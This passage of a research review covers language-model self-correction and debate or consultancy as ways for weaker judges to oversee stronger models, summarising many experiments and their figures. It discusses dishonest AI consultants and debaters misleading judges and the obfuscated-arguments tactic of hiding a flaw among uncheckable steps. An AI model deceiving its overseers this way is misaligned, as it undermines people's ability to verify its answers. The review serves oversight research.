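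These are old models, but Zhang's much larger 2026 survey of 29 open models still found frequent losses. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school word problems and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations. The wording of the instruction still mattered. When 11 models were tested on the reading questions with five different instructions, every instruction lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least, and the ones that pushed hardest for a change made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

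### Detecting an error and repairing it

Li tested three older models on 500 of the more complex school word problems, then asked each model to check and correct the solutions it had got wrong. GPT-3.5, which had solved 66% of the problems, fixed 26.8% of its errors (45 of 168). DeepSeek-Chat had solved 94% and fixed only 16.7% (5 of 30).

These results don't show that weaker models are better at reviewing their work. DeepSeek made so few errors that its 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which contains GPT-3.5's interval of 20% to 34%. The two models also made different kinds of errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. Calculation slips are easier to fix by going over the same steps again.

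Li did not ask the models to revise right answers, so the study did not measure a break rate. According to the formula, at these fix rates, revising every answer would lower GPT-3.5's accuracy if the model broke more than 13.6% of its right answers. For DeepSeek, the limit would be 1.1%.

Fixing an error did not depend on detecting it first. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed 29% when told to verify and correct them, while GPT-3.5 flagged 82% and fixed 27%. The models probably made many of these fixes by solving the problem again. The detection figures are hard to interpret because they cover only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

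The models were bad at locating errors. When Li told each model where it had itself located the mistake, GPT-3.5's fix rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but the number of fixes by DeepSeek rose from 5 to 8 out of 30. A hint that points to the wrong step may keep a model from starting over.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told models whether each answer was right, so the models did not have to detect their own errors. The questions tested mathematical reasoning and had four options, so a model that ruled out its rejected answer and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, and GPT-4o 33.4%, about the same as guessing. Even when told their answers were wrong, Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only about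 17%, roughly half the rate expected from guessing.

Without that help, the five models were between 3 and 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. They could evidently detect some errors, but their accuracy changed little. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.3%, while the others' fell by up to 1.4 percentage points. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Paid non-experts given the same instructions improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average.

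Tao and colleagues conclude that revising without outside information is just generating another answer, because the model's draft contains no new information about the truth. This fits their results but is too strong as a general rule. A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, and a second pass adds computation, which may be enough to improve the answer if checking is easy.

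Newer models still rate their own reasoning generously. In Chen, Xiao and colleagues' (2026) *AstroAlertBench*, models classified objects in telescope images and scored their own reasoning from 0 to 5. In 11 of 13 runs, the model gave itself an average of 4 or more on over 90% of the images. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate, at 60.6%, and gave itself the lowest average score, 3.99. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave itself the highest, 4.89, and was 41.9% accurate. A self-correction loop that stopped when the model gave itself a high score would leave many errors uncorrected.

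### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compares revision across different kinds of task. One is satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding an assignment that works can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses. The other tasks include BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions.

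The table shows results for two of the five model families, in per cent. Stav and colleagues report fixed and broken answers as shares of all questions. Dividing the fixed share by the share of first answers that were wrong, and the broken share by the share that were right, gives the two rates in the formula.

| Model and task | First answer | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | After revision |
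|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 74 | 0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 12 | 77 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 25 | 3 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 16 | 27 | 35.4 |

On SAT problems, all five models improved, by between 3 and 30 points, and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. A model that has checked its answer against every clause has good reason to keep it, but the expert questions can't be checked this way. On those questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its right answers and still gained 2.5 points, because it had so few right answers to lose. It seems to have been sampling new answers more than correcting its old ones.

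Two other language models rated each kind of problem in BBEH by how easily a solver could verify an answer. Kinds with higher ratings tended to gain more from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65). Where a task has no clear standard of correctness, a model may replace a good answer for no reason. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at the same game, so Stav and colleagues treat the drop as a failure of one model on one task, not a general limit of revision.

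Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote over several fresh answers, so voting may produce some of the same gains without any review.

### Tests and tools

Outside feedback can detect a model's errors for it. When Madaan and colleagues added a source that identified wrong answers in mathematics, the gain from revision rose from almost nothing to more than 5 points. For a program, tests can provide this feedback. A failing test shows that something is wrong, and the error message often shows where. The model should also leave a program alone once it passes, which lowers the break rate.

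Tests catch errors only in the code they cover, and a change that fixes one function can break another. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents long programming tasks and let them retry with feedback from the previous attempt. Most of the improvement came on the second attempt. The benchmark also tracked tests that had passed before the agent changed anything. GPT-5.3-Codex kept 95% of these passing on its second attempt and 100% on its third, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 95% to 90%.

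A model also has to act on the feedback. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool for checking whether the web links they cited worked. After correction, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 7.5% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. The smaller model called the tool but then proposed the same dead links again, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds. Such a tool also misses working links to pages that do not support the claim.

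### Revising selectively and sampling again

A system without outside feedback can still choose which answers to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to make this choice from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On the reading questions, revising everything lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On causal inference, selective revision left Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy at 56.1%, although revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every classifier was tested on questions that weren't used to develop it.

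A model can also revise several answers before a vote. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had small models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem and put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with revision, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 81.6% with revision and 79.0% without it.

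Both methods start with the same number of solutions, but they don't generate the same amount of text. Taking eight solutions through four rounds of three steps each produces 104 pieces of writing, compared with eight for the simple vote. The criticism itself also added little. When the researchers left it out and had the models correct their solutions without feedback, the smaller model still scored 55.6% and the larger one 80.4%. Most of the smaller model's gain therefore came from repeatedly rewriting its solutions.

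### Training a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained models to revise their answers better. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on competition mathematics with its first answers and 41.4% after revising them. It corrected about 10% of its wrong answers and changed 30% of its right ones to wrong.

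Training a model to imitate successful corrections made its self-correction worse, because every example showed a change, and the model went on changing right answers. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same nearly stopped the model from correcting anything, and revision raised accuracy only from 53.6% to 54.0%. Another weakness of imitation is that the examples contain the original model's mistakes, and the model makes different ones after training.

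Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, avoids that mismatch because the model works on its own current mistakes. But if training rewards only correct answers, the model can learn either to improve its first answer or to give its best answer first and then repeat it. Both earn the same reward on the training problems, and the model learned the second approach.

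Their method, SCoRe, makes repetition less rewarding. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can therefore earn more only by revising well. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, with a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer is

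*r*₂ + α(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Fixing a wrong answer earns 1 + α and keeping a right one earns 1. Leaving a wrong answer wrong earns nothing, and breaking a right one costs α.

After this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.0% on its first answer and 64.4% after revising. The share of wrong answers it fixed rose only to 14.5%, but the share of right answers it broke fell from 30% to 2.3%, so most of the improvement in revision came from leaving right answers alone. On short programs, revising raised a trained Gemini 1.0 Pro's score from 52.4% to 64.6%.

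The gain looks smaller next to ordinary reinforcement learning for a single answer, which reached 61.8% on mathematics. SCoRe's revised answer was 2.6 points better but required a second solution. With a total of 32 samples, voting over 32 fresh solutions added 7.4 points, while voting over 16 solutions, each revised once, added 10.5.

Developers can also train models directly to check their own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to verify their own solutions became much more accurate at doing so. They also became better at judging other models' solutions and at correcting errors partway through their own reasoning.

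### Revision inside a reasoning model's chain-of-thought

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and keep reasoning before they reply. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much this helps. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and marked every point where a possible answer appeared. More than 90% of the later reflections confirmed the answer before them, and generally fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first possible answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

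Reasoning models may still correct themselves often, because Kang and colleagues counted only what came after a first complete answer. A model that fixes a mistake in its third step before reaching an answer has also corrected itself, but the gain shows up as a better first answer.

Their training experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained two ordinary models on chains cut off after the right answer's first, second or later appearance, up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of training text equal. The models trained on the longest chains were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the difference, and later corrections for only 0.3.

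Revision has a larger effect on puzzles that call for a change of interpretation. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave eleven recent models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the placement of characters stand for a word or phrase. They compared the first candidate answer in each visible chain-of-thought with the final answer, where both were available. Accuracy rose for all eleven models. Qwen 3.8 Max went from 50.0% to 58.4%, correcting 22.8% of its wrong candidates and changing 5.9% of its right ones to wrong answers. Kimi K3 went from 52.5% to 55.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 14.6% to 19.4%. However, the first candidate may be only a passing guess, so these gains probably overstate what a model would lose if it had to answer without revising.

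Between a third and two-thirds of the chains in which the model explicitly noted a conflict, depending on the model, contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also dropped better interpretations after finding them, and Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 60% of the improvements it found. In another test, the researchers removed the earlier reasoning once a model had noticed a conflict. The models then kept the wrong candidate significantly less often, but the share of answers they repaired rose only modestly.

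## Consultancy and debate before a judge who knows less

Unlike a model correcting itself, a judge who hears from a better-informed model gets new information, but has to decide whether to believe it, often with no way to check.

### Consultancy turn by turn

Consultancy began as a baseline for debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave a judge a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one of them correct. The judge could not read the story, but was advised by a consultant who could and who had to defend a randomly assigned answer.

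The judge began by stating how probable each answer seemed. The consultant then wrote up to 1,500 characters, including up to 500 characters of quotations, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions, update the probabilities, and either stop or continue for another round. At the end the judge received a score of

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*,

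where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once scored −1. One who reached 80% after three extra rounds scored −0.47. Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe, and they pay a little for each round.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as consultants. Each consultancy ran for three rounds of up to 300 words each, and the consultants could plan in notes that the judge never saw.

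### Why the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time

Michael and colleagues wanted to simulate the worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns only to sound right. Their consultant, who must defend a falsehood half the time, represents an adviser whose honesty the judge cannot count on.

This choice has a large effect on the scores. Let *q* be the share of sessions in which the consultant defends the right answer, *h* the judge's accuracy in those sessions, and *d* the judge's accuracy in the others. Overall judge accuracy is

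*qh* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

If a judge always believes the consultant, then *h* = 1 and *d* = 0, and the judge scores *q*. In assigned consultancy *q* is 50%, which is no better than chance. In open consultancy the model defends the answer it thinks is right, so a judge who always believes it can score well. The model that Kenton and colleagues used favoured the right answer on 88% of questions with a source text and 71% of questions with images.

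Debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often the model argues for the right answer. Imagine a judge who accepts 95% of a consultant's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, but in a debate accepts 90% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. If the model is assigned the right answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is 57.5% with consultancy and 70% with debate. If the model chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, the figures are 83.0% and 83.6%. Debate's lead shrinks from 12.5 points to 0.6, even though the judge's acceptance rates haven't changed. Assigned consultancy is therefore a fair model of an untrustworthy adviser, but it is misleading for an adviser who is usually right. In both cases, debate reduces the share of wrong answers the judge accepts from 80% to 50%, which may matter more than overall accuracy to a supervisor who mainly fears convincing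 errors. Experiments with a proposer and a critic use open consultancy, in which the model chooses its own answer, as their baseline.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) added two stronger baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge rates two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the researchers combine the ratings. This cancels out any general tendency to believe whoever is speaking. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's. It differs from debate only in lacking replies, so comparing the two measures how much the replies help the judge.

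### Judged debate turn by turn

In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, two copies of a model received the same question and opposite answers to defend. Both wrote opening arguments at the same time. In the second round, each could attack the other's opening, and in the third, each could answer the attack. The judge then read the whole transcript and picked an answer. Debaters had 150 words per turn, half a consultant's limit, so the judge read at most 900 words under either method.

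Some experimenters let the debaters speak in sequence, which gives the second speaker the last word. Others let the judge ask questions between rounds. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, the judge also decided when to stop. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. The scoring did not penalize debaters for extra rounds, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise have argued badly to finish sooner.

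### Refuting a lie, and lies too tangled to refute

The claim by Irving and colleagues that a lie is easier to refute than to tell depends on the liar having to defend every part of a false argument, while the opponent needs only one part that fails and can lead the judge to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a piece of software. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The code's author defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which calls a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A person can now settle the dispute by looking up a version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

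Narrowing the dispute like this saves the judge much work. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones, there are a million claims six levels down, but the debate follows a single path and the judge checks only the last claim on it. Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal play, a judge with limited computing power can decide questions far beyond those it could solve alone.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real models don't have. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for anyone to check. For example, a false result might be backed by a calculation of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know from another method that the result is false, but if it can't check the steps, it can only guess which one is wrong, with a 1% chance of being right. The judge can't reject every argument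 that nobody has fully checked, because that would exclude many true ones. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit it to a 2020 post by Beth Barnes and note that such arguments arose in the experiments behind that post without anyone setting out to produce them.

Their own answer is prover-estimator debate, which changes who has to find the flaw:

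1. The prover states an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until a person can judge what is left.

In the 100-step example, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance of being right. If neither side can find the error, the prover cannot point to a step for which 99% is clearly unreasonable, so the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

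Some true arguments also lose under this protocol. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps to hold, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% cuts the chance that they all hold to about 37%, assuming the steps are independent. An estimator could therefore defeat a sound argument by slightly doubting every step. For an honest prover to win, the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims barely affect the conclusion. A program with many overlapping tests can meet this condition because the conclusion depends little on any single test. The protocol may reject a correct answer that rests on a long chain of deductions, since such a chain may not be stable. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found the error and corrected it in a 2026 revision.

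Other doubts concern the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that a compelling lie may beat the correct answer on questions such as which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy is better, where misleading arguments are harder to expose than in algebra. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Irving and Askell's idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum ability. Both points depend on how actual judges respond to arguments, so a proof cannot settle either.

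### Experiments with human debaters

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran the first tests of debate on hard reading questions. People debated before human judges for one turn in the first study and two turns in the second. Kenton and colleagues report that neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues tried again with longer debates and better debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and most readers got the questions wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text. Judges could almost never guess the answers from general knowledge. The researchers also ran both methods with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

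| Method | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate was 10 points better than consultancy (p = 0.04), and debates were about a third shorter. Judges scored above −1 on average only in human debate, so in the other three conditions they would have done better by answering 50% immediately. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time.

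Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer the opening arguments. Better debaters and more patient judges could prevent many of these debate errors, whereas a more skilled dishonest consultant would only hide evidence better.

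When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Consultancy looks safer when the consultant argues false cases badly, so this result is weak evidence about models that can argue them well.

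### More persuasive models

Khan and colleagues got a clear result with models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo argued about the same kind of story and question, and either people or GPT-4-Turbo judged. The table gives judge accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story itself. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the text, and consultancy closed about 13%. Human judges also knew fairly well when to trust their verdicts. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and their accuracy on those was 94%. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

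The researchers then varied how persuasive the models were. They had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and a second model choose the one most likely to persuade the judge. They ranked 20 debaters, built from four models, in a tournament using Elo ratings, the chess rating system in which a player rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of the time. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Higher-rated debaters were better at defending both right and wrong answers, but they also had a larger advantage when defending the right one. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate.

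Judges' accuracy in consultancy declines partly because they agree more often with more persuasive consultants. If the consultant defends the wrong answer in 50 of 100 sessions, a judge who agrees with the consultant in 90 must accept at least 40 wrong answers, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Arnesen and colleagues note that Khan's judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. When they trained a judge to be less agreeable, its accuracy no longer fell as consultants became more persuasive, but it did not rise. Debate has no such limit, because a judge who agrees with one debater must disagree with the other.

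The improvement in debate may also have come more from stronger debaters finding better evidence than from their arguing better. Persuasiveness depended mainly on which model was arguing, and the stronger debaters used more genuine quotations. Kenton and colleagues found no clear gain in judge accuracy from picking the most persuasive of four arguments by the same model.

### Evidence, comparison and refutation

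Khan and colleagues tested how much the evidence mattered. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and it was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Free argument helped whoever was defending the wrong answer. Without verified quotations, that debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge would have no way to check it.

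Arnesen and colleagues included two extra baselines that separate the other parts of a debate. They used small Llama models they had trained to persuade, with a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, on 433 questions of the same kind.

| Method | What it adds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A separate case for each answer | 72% |
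| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Replies to the other side | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate came without either side answering the other. The other two may not come from the replies either, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. Debates with a single turn, where nobody could reply, gave verdicts as accurate as debates with two. Refutation, the central mechanism in the theory, seems to have helped the judges little here. However, these were 8-billion-parameter models, and poor refutations are weak evidence of how much good ones would help. In the earlier study by Michael and colleagues, judges rated GPT-4 at 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, and even the competitive human debaters at 2.5.

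### Judges who can see everything the debaters see

All of these experiments hid a text from the judge. A future model's advantage may instead be that it reasons better than the judge, and a quotation tool can't give the judge that ability. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested nine sets of questions. Three had a source article that only the debaters could read. Five were text questions on which everyone had the same information, covering mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The last had university-level questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models judged.

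Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task. How debate compared with a judge answering alone depended on the judge and on whether there was an information gap.

| Judge | Debate against answering alone, article hidden | Debate against answering alone, same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
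| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct answering did not clearly differ (p = 0.11). When a question was based on an article, every judge did best by reading the article, so debate is an imperfect substitute for access to the evidence.

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, which fits the idea that a judge needs a minimum level of ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself and had little to learn from them. The relevant cases for scalable oversight are therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which benefited little or not at all when there was no information gap. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates. If so, some practice at judging might help.

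Debates of three rounds were no better than debates of one, and asking the judge to reason before its verdict made no difference or lowered its accuracy. The second result seems to conflict with the large gains that judges get from reasoning when they compare two answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge who works through the problem may ignore better reasoning from the debaters. Their judges were also older models that weren't trained to produce long chains-of-thought.

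The researchers also looked at open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given by itself and the other opposes it. Judges were somewhat less accurate than with open consultancy when that answer was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong. Where the judge could not see the article, open consultancy gave higher accuracy overall, because the model was right 88% of the time and doubting it was usually a mistake. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and the weaker ones did better with open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues assigned the sides rather than letting the models choose, then picked out the sessions in which the model happened to be defending the answer it preferred.

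### Judges who begin with a mistaken belief

Judges in the reading experiments started with no opinion, but people who supervise AI systems will often have one, and it may be wrong. The study by Carro and colleagues covered ten topics, and about half the human judges began with a mistaken general belief about theirs, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. On that topic, the judge had to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s: that the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. For the second statement, which was false, it argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". The judges had no source text to consult and no tool to verify quotations.

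The 92 people in the debate group improved from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while the 80 in the consultancy group fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The table shows percentages for both groups, divided by the general belief people started with.

| Method and starting belief | Before | After | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 61.7 | 70.2 | 12.8 | 4.3 |
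| Debate, mistaken belief | 20.0 | 44.4 | 28.9 | 4.4 |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 60.4 | 58.3 | 20.8 | 22.9 |
| Consultancy, mistaken belief | 37.5 | 34.4 | 18.8 | 21.9 |

Consultancy changed many judges' minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better, as would be expected if they simply followed a consultant who was wrong half the time. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell slightly. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58% to 68%, and accuracy also rose.

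The evidence for debate is weaker than those two headline changes suggest. Debate raised judges' accuracy from below chance to 57.6%, but with 92 judges the 95% confidence interval is roughly 47% to 67%, so their final accuracy may be no better than guessing. Final accuracy differed by 8.9 points between debate and consultancy, with an interval of about −6 to 24. The changes in accuracy differed by 18.8 points, but the debate group started 10 points lower and had more room to improve. Most judges with a mistaken belief still chose the false statement after the debate.

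Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, and Carro and colleagues take this to mean that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. The final score is not distinguishable from chance either.

Combining judges helped more. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote. The votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. When people discussed the debate with each other instead, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, though they became more confident.

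The next table shows the scores of language models that acted as judges without being instructed to hold a particular belief. The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
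| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). The small models lost accuracy at least partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when the researchers tested it, so its loss needs another explanation.

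Most models had already learned the facts, so the researchers also instructed them to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and that of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant gains. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy hardly changed, because debate raised it slightly when the assigned belief was correct and lowered it slightly when the belief was mistaken. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly, and its accuracy with the mistaken belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These instructions imitate a person's convictions imperfectly. They told the model to answer from an assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave good reasons, so a model that keeps the belief may only be following the first instruction.

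Panels of model judges did not reliably improve accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority gave way whether or not they were right. In panels of seven judges with different models and assigned personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief the judge already holds. That would explain why models judging stories hidden from them gained so much in the study by Khan and colleagues, while models that already knew the facts gained little here. They also suggest that the gap in ability between judge and debaters can be too small, as with Claude Sonnet 4, or too large, as with the small models. GPT-5.2 fits that account poorly, because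 it is newer and stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 but was the one that improved.

The closest earlier study, by Rahman and colleagues in 2025, used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people hold firmer views. According to Carro and colleagues, debate also did better than consultancy in that study, but the gains were smaller for human judges, who had started out more accurate. Models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged more accurately than both the human participants and models without such a role. In the newer study, models with an assigned belief ended up only about as accurate as people.

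## A critic for a judge who can see the whole problem

A judge who can read both the question and the proposed answer doesn't need the models to reveal hidden facts, but a critic can still save the judge from having to search for errors. For example, finding an input that makes a program fail may take hours, while tracing the program on that input takes minutes, and the judge can do that without trusting the critic.

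In a competitive programming example from Elasky and colleagues, the task was to build a tree of *n* nodes with a given total, or to report that none exists. The total is calculated by counting, for each node, that node and everything below it, then adding up the counts. The proposer's program treated any total from *n* up to a maximum as possible. A judge who saw only the program traced the examples in the task, found nothing wrong and accepted it. In a debate, a critic pointed out that the total can never be less than 2*n* − 1. The judge checked this with three nodes. A root with two leaves gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would accept a total of 3. The judge rejected the program, which passed only 4 of its 10 hidden tests.

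The idea of using critics this way is older than these debates. According to Elasky and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques written by models helped people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes made up problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

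### Accuracy and macro-F1

Suppose a strong model writes 100 answers, 70 correct and 30 wrong, and a weaker judge has to label each one.

| Judge | Correct answers endorsed (of 70) | Wrong answers endorsed (of 30) | Judge accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 65 | 20 | 75% | 0.64 |
| With a critic | 64 | 9 | 85% | 0.82 |
| Endorses everything | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.41 |

Alone, the judge accepts 65 correct answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 75%. With the critic, it accepts 64 correct answers and rejects 21 wrong ones, which raises its accuracy to 85%. Accuracy is a weak measure here, since a judge that never rejects anything (last row) scores only five points lower than the judge alone.

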